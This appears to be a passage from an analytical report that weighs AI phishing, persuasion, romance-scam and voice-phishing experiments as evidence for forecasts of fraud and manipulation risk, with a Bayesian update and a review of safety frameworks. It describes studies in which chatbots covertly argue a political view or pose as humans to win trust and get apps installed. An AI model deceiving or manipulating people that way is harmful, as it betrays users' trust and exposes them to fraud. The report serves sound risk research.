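Those experiments paid people to talk. Outside the experiments, a persuader has to get the message to people and then get them to accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two steps. Email makes the first step easy, as long as the lure gets past the filter, but a persuasive conversation requires the other person's time.

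*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both steps with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before being randomly assigned to one of three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural chances to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

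| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, so it rarely had a chance to persuade, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The researchers had chosen the subject because it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money, but after five weeks the chatbot had reached only a third of the group. Halfway through, they added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot to increase mentions.

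Low exposure doesn't fully explain the covert chatbot's small effect. Even among people it actually reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one, so the arguments were much less developed.

Timing may also exaggerate the gap. People in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while most covert mentions were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. This analysis was unplanned and the group wasn't chosen at random, but the result suggests that recency explains some of the gap, though not most of it.

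Covert persuasion hides its purpose, as phishing does, yet it had almost no effect. The difference is that a phisher chooses when to send the message and needs only one action from the target, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the right subject to come up and then change a belief with a passing remark. Its users also noticed, rating it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it.

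For political forecasts, reach can matter more than skill. If an open conversation shifts support by 21 points among those who have one, and one voter in twenty agrees to have one, support among all voters rises by about one point:

21 × 0.05 ≈ 1.

A 50% more persuasive AI would raise this to about 1.6 points. Getting one voter in five to talk would raise it to 4.2 points.

The human baseline also differs between politics and fraud. Campaigns mostly persuade through advertising, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts in experiments on 19,145 people. This comparison, like one with generic phishing, shows what AI adds to a cheap mass method. But campaigns can show adverts to people who would never talk to a chatbot.

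### Scams that take days or weeks

Romance-baiting scams come closest to combining phishing with persuasion. The scammer contacts a stranger under a false identity, builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested the middle stage. Participants chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%.

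These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Only 22 of the 32 people who started the study finished it, so the percentages represent about ten people and four people. The paper reports the difference as significant, but each person had both partners, so the proper test depends on how many people installed one app but not the other. With ten and four, an exact test gives a significant result only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If even one of them didn't, the result just misses the usual threshold.

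The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and are often desperate because they are doing forced labour. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so the difference in apps may explain some of the gap.

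The evidence on trust is somewhat better. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy overall (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, even though they were told to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Several praised it as a good listener. But an employee with other work to do may have been less attentive than software that is always available. That availability would be an advantage for a criminal, but it isn't evidence of greater skill at persuasion.

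Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. In one division of about 300 people, 87% made first contact with victims or built trust. Once a victim trusted them, they handed the conversation to senior specialists who extracted the money. Insiders considered that stage too important to leave to AI, and said that forced labour was still cheaper than automating the rest.

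These gangs lose money if they misjudge what AI can do, so their choices are some evidence of its abilities. In early 2025 they considered AI a good assistant for conversation but didn't trust it to ask victims for money. The models have improved a lot since then, and the researchers expect the early stages to become fully automated as prices fall.

Much of the other research on scam conversations has no human targets. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) and *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), AI models play both the scammer and the victim. This is a safe way to study how models behave when asked to run a scam, but it can't show whether a person would pay.

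### Phone calls

The best-known experiment on AI phone scams is *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024). Its AI system phoned 240 online volunteers and tried to get sensitive information from them. The experiment included no human callers. The system succeeded with 52% of the volunteers overall, 77% of those who had received no warning about such calls, and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning.

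The volunteers played employees of an invented company with invented secrets. Giving a secret away had no consequences for them, and some may have thought that a helpful employee would answer. The researchers say that their results can't be directly extrapolated to the real world. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't measure persuasion uplift. It's better evidence on cost, which was between $0.50 and $1.16 per success.

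*The Sound of Persuasion*, a larger experiment on political phone calls, also didn't compare AI with human callers. It tested male-sounding against female-sounding AI voices in calls to 4,300 people.

At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, an AI competed against humans at phoning real companies and getting unsuspecting employees to reveal things like which antivirus software they used. Each side had 22 minutes. The AI achieved 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450 because their objectives were worth more on average. Carpenter (2024), who helped build the AI, described the match in *Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, a post on the blog of a company that sells security training.

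One match can't settle much, and its organisers weren't neutral. *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay, 2024) reports that the couple who ran the contest also competed as the human team. One of them, Stephanie Carruthers, had led IBM's phishing test the year before, and her side narrowly beat the AI both times. The rules banned asking for passwords or using fear, so the contest tested how well each side could get small favours from employees, which is closer to phishing than to persuading someone to hand over their savings.

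The strongest evidence on costly choices comes from debt collection, where AI callers were substantially less effective than humans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied real calls asking borrowers to repay overdue loans, partly through a randomised experiment. Bringing in humans after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues link the difference to AI's weaker ability to get promises from people.

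The paper dates from March 2025, so its AI callers are outdated, and voice systems have probably improved faster than most AI systems. Unlike fraud victims, the borrowers owed the money and knew why someone was calling. Still, this is the only one of these call studies in which people's decisions cost them real money, and its result is the opposite of what the text debates would suggest. A promise to a person may feel more binding than a promise to a machine. If so, AI would be less effective whenever people realised they were talking to one, and scammers would have a strong reason to hide it.

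### Which forecasts phishing evidence can inform

Phishing experiments are most useful for forecasts about other quick, deceptive requests. They become less useful as the target has more time to think, more to lose and more chances to ask questions.

| Forecast | What phishing experiments contribute | Evidence that should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and stolen passwords from AI-written emails | A nearly direct measurement | Large phishing experiments that count passwords as well as clicks |
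| Replies to a scammer's first message | A reasonable guide, since the first message works like a lure | Experiments that count replies to unexpected messages |
| Money lost in romance or investment scams | Little beyond the first reply | Long conversations with human targets and experienced human persuaders |
| Phone fraud | Little, except on the value of a believable pretext | Calls with both AI and human callers |
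| Donations and petitions | Very little | Experiments that record what people do |
| Political opinion | Almost nothing | Persuasion experiments, combined with data on how many people would have the conversation |

Direct experiments should replace phishing evidence altogether in forecasts of political persuasion, because they test AI against stronger human opponents and measure the outcome being forecast. Phishing experiments suggest that AI roughly ties with skilled humans, but the text debates suggest that it clearly beats them, as long as people are willing to talk and AI can write at any length.

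Investment fraud is harder to forecast because neither phishing nor persuasion experiments cover the whole scam. The number of victims depends on how many people reply to the first message and how many of those eventually pay. Phishing experiments can inform the first number. For the second, forecasters have studies of a text debate about policy, a £1 donation and debt-collection calls, plus a chat study with 22 people. The results conflict on whether AI or a human would do better.

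## Calculating the update

Two experiments have sent people both AI-tailored emails and emails by skilled human writers. Heiding and colleagues found that the two did equally well among university volunteers. Czybik and colleagues found that university staff clicked the AI's emails 0.43 times as often as a senior researcher's. A forecaster can combine these results with an earlier belief to estimate AI's success ratio for a single spear-phishing message. The estimate depends mostly on how much uncertainty the forecaster adds for bias and how fast they think models have improved since the experiments.

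### Combining the two experiments

Success ratios are easier to combine as logarithms. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from a tie, in opposite directions, but their ordinary average is 1.25. Their natural logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, average to 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, or a tie.

Suppose the forecaster's prior for the log ratio is a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They expect a tie and put 95% probability on ratios from 0.38 to 2.7. This prior gives a 21% chance that AI succeeds at least 1.5 times as often as a skilled human. It suits someone who knows that language models write fluently but hasn't seen any phishing results.

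The prior and the two results each get a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

A result with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. The prior is weighted the same way, using its standard deviation in place of the standard error.

| | Log ratio | Standard error | Weight at face value | Weight with allowance for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
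| Heiding and colleagues | −0.006 | 0.261 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| Czybik and colleagues | −0.848 | 0.185 | 29.2 | 3.5 |

The new estimate is the weighted average of the three log ratios. At face value, that is

(4.0 × 0 + 14.7 × −0.006 + 29.2 × −0.848) ÷ 47.9 ≈ −0.52.

The new standard error is 1 ÷ √47.9, or about 0.14. Converting back from logarithms gives a success ratio of 0.60, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.79. On this calculation, AI is almost certainly worse than a skilled human.

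That is too confident, because it assumes that both experiments measured the same thing with only random error. Their log ratios differ by 0.84. If the true ratio were the same in both places, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred pairs of experiments.

The forecaster should therefore add an allowance for bias. With an allowance of 0.5 for each study, the standard errors become

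√(0.261² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.56 and √(0.185² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.53.

The weights fall to 3.1 and 3.5. The 3,276 people who received spear phishing in Braunschweig now carry barely more weight than 50 volunteers, because most of the uncertainty no longer comes from chance. The weighted average is −0.28, which gives a success ratio of 0.75 and a range of 0.41 to 1.38. The probability that AI does better than the human falls from 50% in the prior to 18%, and the probability that it does at least 1.5 times as well falls from 21% to about 1%.

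The gap between the results suggests that 0.5 is a sensible size for the allowance. Taking the squared gap, subtracting the part that chance explains and splitting the rest between the two studies gives

√[(0.84² − 0.261² − 0.185²) ÷ 2] ≈ 0.55.

Two studies can't determine this number precisely, but they do show that it should be well above zero.

The gap exists partly because only the human writer in Braunschweig tailored each email. A forecaster interested in attackers who would tailor every message even without AI could reasonably use only the Braunschweig result, which gives 0.67 with the same prior and allowance. Using only the volunteer trial gives 1.00. The 0.75 is a compromise for someone who doesn't know which kind of human effort AI will replace.

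### Changing the prior and the allowance

Forecasters can reasonably disagree about both inputs. A small prior standard deviation means the forecaster was already fairly sure of a near tie.

| Allowance for bias | Prior standard deviation 0.25 | Prior standard deviation 0.5 | Prior standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.85) | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.79) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.77) |
| 0.25 | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | 0.67 (0.44 to 1.02) | 0.63 (0.40 to 0.99) |
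| 0.5 | 0.88 (0.58 to 1.32) | 0.75 (0.41 to 1.38) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.37) |
| 1 | 0.95 (0.60 to 1.52) | 0.87 (0.39 to 1.95) | 0.75 (0.24 to 2.38) |

Every estimate is below 1, so neither input changes the direction of the update. But with an allowance of 0.5 or more, the range always includes a modest AI advantage.

The update also depends on the centre of the prior. If the standard deviation and the allowance are both 0.5, someone who started at a ratio of 1.5 would end at 0.88, and someone who started at 0.67 would end at 0.65. The optimist about AI moves much further than the sceptic, as we should expect when the evidence is closer to the sceptic's view.

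The calculation also assumes that the two studies' biases are unrelated. The studies could share some bias, since both took place at universities, where people get many invitations from strangers. If the whole allowance for bias were shared, the estimate would barely change, at 0.76, but the range would widen to 0.38–1.55.

Other experiments compared AI with skilled writers, though not on individually tailored emails. Adding the one on 9,000 university staff, where AI's success ratio was 1.11, raises the estimate from 0.75 to 0.84. Adding Hoxhunt's March 2025 test raises it further to 0.91, with a range of 0.58 to 1.44. The second addition is harder to defend, because Hoxhunt doesn't report whether it assigned users at random, and AI did worse in its two earlier rounds. A forecaster who accepts all this evidence should expect the models tested to do about as well as skilled writers.

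### Allowing for newer models

The two experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and local models of up to 14 billion parameters. All of these are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the 0.75 is an estimate for older models.

A larger allowance for bias isn't the right correction, because it widens the range equally in both directions, while newer models are more likely to do better than worse. A forecaster should shift the estimate instead. If both experiments are treated as two years out of date and the success ratio grows by a share *g* each year,

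ratio now = 0.75 × (1 + g)².

| Assumed growth in the ratio per year | Ratio now (95% range) | Chance that AI beats a skilled human | Chance that it does at least 1.5 times as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 (0.41 to 1.38) | 18% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.67) | 38% | 5% |
| 25% | 1.18 (0.65 to 2.15) | 70% | 22% |
| 50% | 1.70 (0.93 to 3.10) | 96% | 66% |

Growth of 15% a year is enough to eliminate the deficit. This growth assumption matters more than anything in the previous table, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about it.

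Each experiment tested its systems at only one time, so neither shows a trend. Comparing the volunteer trial with the same team's 2023 study gives very different results depending on which 2023 figures are used. The ratio of AI's results to the experts' rose by about 130% measured from GPT-4 working alone, and by about 60% measured from GPT-4 with the experts' method. If the 2023 figures leave out people who may never have seen the email, the ratio fell by 3%. Hoxhunt's ratio grew by about a third per year, but only because its human lures got fewer clicks.

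Political persuasion offers a rough comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute added 1.6 points to the shift in people's opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the figure from that study as about 1.8, on a typical shift of 12, which is a gain of roughly 15%. If the same percentage gain held for phishing and compute grew tenfold in two years, the ratio would rise only from 0.75 to 0.87. But researching a target depends on abilities that a political chat hardly uses, such as finding the right person online and noticing which facts matter, and these may have improved much faster.

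Steady percentage growth also can't continue for long, because the ratio can't exceed 1.85 where skilled humans fool 54% of recipients, or about 4.1 where they fool 24%.

A forecaster who doesn't know *g* should include that uncertainty. Suppose they expect growth of 15% a year but think anything from a 14% fall to a 54% rise is plausible. (A fall is possible if people learn to distrust the kind of email AI tends to write.) The estimate for today's models is then 1.00, with a range of 0.43 to 2.3 and a 17% chance that AI does at least 1.5 times as well. The prior had a centre of 1, a range of 0.38 to 2.7 and a 21% chance, so the update is small.

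This result depends on made-up inputs, and a forecaster who is confident of fast progress will get a higher number. That confidence comes from what they know about AI in general rather than from the phishing experiments. The table also treats the prior as a belief about the models tested. Someone whose prior was about today's models would need to adjust the two results for age before combining them. At 25% a year, this gives 1.00 instead of 1.18.

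One more experiment could greatly reduce this uncertainty. An organisation could send tailored emails written by an old model to one group of staff and by a new model to a similar group. If the old model's click rate was 10%, about 1,600 recipients per model would give an 80% chance of detecting click-rate growth of 15% a year over two years. The Braunschweig experiment sent AI spear phishing to 3,310 people, which is enough for such a comparison.

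### What the experiments imply for other forecasts

The update is clearer when AI replaces generic phishing. Czybik and colleagues' data give a success ratio of 1.8 among similar people, and the volunteer trial gives 4.7, based on three clicks in the control group. With the same prior and allowance, these combine to about 1.7, with a range of 0.87 to 3.2. This estimate is cautious because most people would start above 1, given that tailoring presumably helps. But it depends heavily on the small volunteer trial, since the Braunschweig data alone would give about 1.3.

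The forecaster needs much less caution when updating on cost per success. In the Braunschweig experiment, a click cost about 4 to more than 50 times as much with the human writer as with AI, depending on the writer's wage. AI would still be cheaper at both wages if real attackers got half as many clicks from it as the experiment did. Doubts about bias and model age hardly affect the direction of this update, and newer models would probably increase AI's advantage.

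Forecasts of the volume of personalised phishing should rise for the same reason, although low cost only gives attackers a motive to send more. Czybik and colleagues cite Barracuda's estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Tailored phishing could therefore grow tenfold and still make up only about 1% of phishing emails. Breaches would probably grow less than tenfold, because today's spear phishing includes carefully prepared attacks on valuable targets, and the additional messages would mostly go to people less worth attacking.

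A rough calculation shows why forecasts of fraud losses should move less. Phishing and business email compromise accounted for about $3.2 billion of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025. Suppose all of those $3.2 billion in losses began with generic lures, attackers replaced every lure with AI spear phishing, and the losses rose 1.8-fold as a result. That would add about $2.6 billion, or 12% of all reported losses. These assumptions overstate the effect of AI spear phishing, because some of the attacks already used tailored messages and banks would stop some of the extra theft. But the calculation leaves out any increase in the number of messages, which could matter more than the higher success rate.

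Phishing results should have no weight in a forecast of political persuasion and very little in a forecast of manipulation in long conversations. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is much better than experienced scammers at extracting money over several weeks, a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for the phishing results seems about right, and it would raise that chance to 22%.

| Forecast | Direction | Size of the update from phishing experiments | Main reason |
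|---|---|---|---|
| Success of a tailored message, AI against a skilled human, for the models tested | Down | Moderate, from 1 to about 0.75 | One clear defeat for AI and one imprecise tie |
| The same, for models of late 2026 | Unclear | Close to none | Plausible improvement since the tests could cancel the deficit |
| Success of AI spear phishing against generic phishing | Up | Moderate, to about 1.7 | Both experiments favour AI tailoring, though much of the increase depends on the small one |
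| Cost per success | Down | Large | AI saves far more labour than it could plausibly lose in clicks |
| Volume of personalised phishing | Up | Large, but with uncertain timing | Tailoring becomes worthwhile against ordinary targets |
| Fraud losses | Up | Small | Phishing accounts for a limited share, and later defences stop some theft |
| Political persuasion | None | None | Direct experiments replace the phishing evidence |
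| Manipulation in long conversations | Up | Very small | The experiments inform only the first reply |

### What expert panels and forecasting platforms expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the closest published forecast. The institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI. It asked for one forecast assuming AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

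| Year | Median forecast, slow AI progress | Median forecast, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid progress. In the calculation above, better-tailored messages would add only 12%, so they could explain less than a quarter of the gap. Many respondents named AI-enabled deception as a main cause of future losses, but they included deepfakes and automated targeting as well as personalised messages. The institute's summary of their reasons doesn't mention any phishing experiment.

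The median forecasts also imply that fraud losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. The median forecasts imply growth to 2031 of about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress, in which AI can outperform the best humans. However, the experts give a one-in-four chance that losses reach $93 billion or more in the rapid case.

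These numbers are consistent with a large update on cost and a small one on losses, but they can't confirm it because the two forecasts don't isolate AI's effect on fraud. Rapid AI progress would also change banking, police work and security software.

Forecasting platforms are less useful here. In January 2025, eight forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would rate a model's persuasion risk as "High" or above by the end of that year (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*). OpenAI stopped using the persuasion category in April, so the outcome then depended as much on company policy as on AI's abilities.

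Before the phishing experiments, Metaculus' *Will Chase Bank send a notice to customers about updates* (2022) asked whether the bank would mention AI-driven social engineering when telling customers about new security measures. Forecasters gave this a 10% chance by the start of 2024, and it didn't happen. The same page lists a 78% chance that someone will report an AI system successfully blackmailing a person for more than $1,000 by the end of 2028. A single case would settle that question, so the probability could be high even if AI is no better at blackmail than people are.

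### How official reports and AI companies use the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces one of the AI emails from the preprint by Heiding and colleagues as an example of persuasive content, and cites the preprint again for the point that AI agents can research their targets. It does not cite the preprint for the 54% click rate or the tie with experts. Its table of representative manipulation experiments covers subjects such as politics, conspiracy theories and trivia, but not phishing.

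The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to a recent increase in phishing and deepfakes. Its reasons are that AI is clearly capable of such attacks and that several sources describe criminals using it. This judgement is about adoption and doesn't require AI messages to be more persuasive than human ones, so it fits the cost-and-scale view best.

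The review finds little systematic evidence, however, that AI manipulation in general is widespread in the real world, or more effective there than what humans write. It also notes that distributing content often costs more than producing it. Email is a partial exception, because attackers can send a message to almost anyone whose address they have.

The review, published in February 2026, concludes that AI is at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments and can match human experts in writing static text. It is already out of date in one respect, because Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown AI beating elite debaters in conversation.

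AI companies' safety frameworks set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when it interacts with people in certain high-stakes situations, and if this is likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and recommends that developers protect such a model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

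Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. This measure resembles persuasion uplift, but it would also count harm that grows only because AI makes manipulation cheaper. Even so, a single click on an email is a poor measure of whether AI meets a threshold about changing beliefs during an interaction, and the company cites no phishing study in defining that threshold.

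Google DeepMind's own tests are a closer match. In the method it described in March (Google DeepMind, 2026), researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign each person to a non-AI baseline or to one of two AI conditions, only one of which involves explicit steering. They then measure attitudes again and observe participants' behavior. A phishing trial would add little, because its participants never knowingly discuss anything with the AI.

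OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, dropped persuasion on the grounds that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria and often need solutions across society. The framework covers severe harms, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Social engineering now appears only as something an autonomous AI might need to do during a larger attack. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive".

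Phishing evidence probably wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision. The fall in the cost of tailored phishing might meet one of its criteria, that existing tools couldn't produce the same outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The size of the harm is the bigger obstacle. Even the experts' forecast of $70 billion for 2031 is well short of hundreds of billions, although it covers only losses that people report to the FBI. Worldwide damage could be much larger, but *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which reviews 27 estimates, warns that security companies' headline figures may be inflated, making it hard for AI developers to judge when a model might cross a damage threshold.

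OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document lists harmful manipulation as a risk but doesn't set levels of ability for it, although it does for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand.

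The document's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Phishing fits these poorly. The document defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while cheap personalised phishing would mostly cause many small losses.
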